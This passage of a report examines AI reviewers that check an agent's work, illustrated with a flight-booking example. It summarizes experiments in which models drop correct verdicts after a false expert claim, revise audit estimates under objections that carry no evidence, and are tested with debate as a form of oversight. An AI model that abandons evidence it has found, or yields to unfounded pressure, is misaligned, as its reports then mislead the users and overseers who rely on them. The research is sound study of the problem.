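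| Model | Accuracy without the claim | Right verdicts that the false claim reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 287 of 747 (38%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 78 of 731 (11%) |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 169 of 707 (24%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 196 of 691 (28%) |

The most accurate model was also the easiest to mislead. Sonnet 4.6 had produced some of the work itself, which may have made it more reluctant to fault that work. In one case, a model confirmed that all 200 customer records were in the database, then declared the task a failure because the expert had said so. In most of the two Claude models' reversals, the model likewise reached the right conclusion and then deferred, and investigating for longer didn't prevent this.

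Some deference is reasonable, since a real expert's verdict would be evidence. The claim also led the models to correct some wrong verdicts. Sonnet 4.6 made 81 helpful reversals and 78 harmful ones, but Opus 4.7 made only 150 helpful reversals and 287 harmful ones. In a test of remedies, an instruction not to defer to earlier verdicts lowered Sonnet 4.6's rate of harmful reversals from 18% to 5%, but it also lowered the rate of helpful ones from 30% to 12%.

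For a personal assistant, the agent's rationale is a claim of this kind. Reading "I compared every flight and A is the best" may influence the assistant before it has opened a fare page. False claims of success reversed 5% to 36% of correct "failed" verdicts, depending on the type of task. To limit this influence, the assistant could rank the flights from the search results before it reads which one the agent chose. Brown and colleagues didn't test this order.

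In a test of wording, Sonnet 4.6 went on to report 46% to 65% of the error types it hadn't reported before when a note asserted that the work contained them, compared with 22% to 24% when the note only asked it to check for them. A user who suspects a problem with the luggage allowance should therefore ask the assistant to check it rather than say that the agent got it wrong.

### Pressure to change an answer

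Wang's experiment tested what happens when someone objects to a model's answer. The AI agents acted as senior associates in an audit. In one case, a company had set aside $850,000 for customers who might not pay, while the audit team expected about $1.9 million to $2 million. The partner in charge, a colleague of equal rank, a reviewer from another firm or the client's finance chief then objected that the agent's estimate was too high or too low. Wang ran 12 model settings and analysed 9,050 responses.

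This table gives the share of trials in which five of the models changed their estimates:

| Model | Neutral request to confirm | Partner says "too high" | Partner says "too low" | Client says "too high" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3% | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 11% | 44% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 8% | 75% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25% | 94% | 100% | 42% |
| Gemma 4 31B with reasoning | 8% | 100% | 100% | 8% |

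Most models resisted the client, who had an interest in the result, but many yielded to people who had no such interest. Hints of a promotion or a job offer made the models revise less, and they often reported the hint as a threat to their independence. Neither a model's size nor how much it reasoned explained which models yielded in both directions. Developers therefore have to test the particular model they plan to use as a reviewer.

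The cases had no correct estimate, so the experiment measures how far the estimates moved, not how accurate they were. But the objections contained no information about the accounts, and the same models did respond to evidence. When the client supplied three supporting documents at the start, 11 of the 12 settings gave estimates significantly closer to the client's figure. Another limitation is that the objections only stated disagreement, while an airline's sales agent would probably offer arguments.

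Wang suggests instructing agents to treat an objection without evidence as a request for evidence, though he hasn't tested this. A personal assistant would need to apply the rule differently to facts and preferences. A user who says "I don't mind early starts" has given new evidence, so the assistant should remove the £40. But if the user says "I'm sure I'll make the connection", the assistant should keep the 12% and show where it came from.

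### Letting the user hear both sides

When the agent and the assistant disagree, they can also present both cases to the user. This resembles *debate*, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two systems argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model decides between them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the mixed results that followed. In 2022, short debates didn't help judges. Later debates helped when the debaters could read a text the judge couldn't see, but debates without that advantage weren't consistently better than having judges answer directly.

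Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 people in total. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological subject, such as supersonic aircraft. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements instead, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

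Debate improved accuracy, but by less than it first appears. The debate group started below the 50% that guessing would give, partly because the researchers wanted about half of the participants to begin with a mistaken belief. After the debate, that group was about nine points more accurate than the group with one adviser.

An earlier experiment on claims about COVID-19, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), also found that people judged the claims more accurately after a debate than after hearing one adviser. A lone adviser lowered accuracy most when it contradicted people who accepted the scientific consensus. Their accuracy fell from 65.5% to 52.6%.

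AI judges benefited less reliably from debate. In one comparison by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. This is a reason to show the user an important disagreement instead of having a third model settle it.

Debate is best suited to disputed facts, such as whether last season's delays are a good guide to this week's. It can't reveal an option that neither side has found. If the agent and the assistant both overlooked the train, the user would hear good arguments about two flights without learning that the train was better.

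### Choosing the right check

Outside evidence helps most when the doubt is about something a source can settle, such as a fare or an arrival time. Suppose a direct lookup catches every error of this kind, and these are half of the agent's errors. The assistant that misses 70% of errors then has only the other half to find, so missed errors fall from 14% to 7% and wrong outcomes from 18% to 11%. Models sometimes find the right evidence and then disregard it, so ordinary software should make the comparison wherever it can. For example, a program can check whether £290 is more than £260 without being influenced by an expert's opinion.

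A different model is more useful for finding gaps in the reasoning or the search, such as an unstated assumption about luggage. It should be about as capable as the agent, since weak reviewers added little in Song's experiment and missed stronger models' errors in *Hard2Verify*. Its objections should point to something the agent or the user can check.

Agreement among models cannot establish what an early start is worth to this user. Six models might all answer £40 because they have learned what travellers typically pay. The assistant should ask the user when the choice depends on a preference like this, or on a fact only the user knows, such as whether they could join the meeting by video. But if the agent and the assistant disagree about how often the connection failed in the last 92 days, the assistant should check the delay records again, because the user could only guess.
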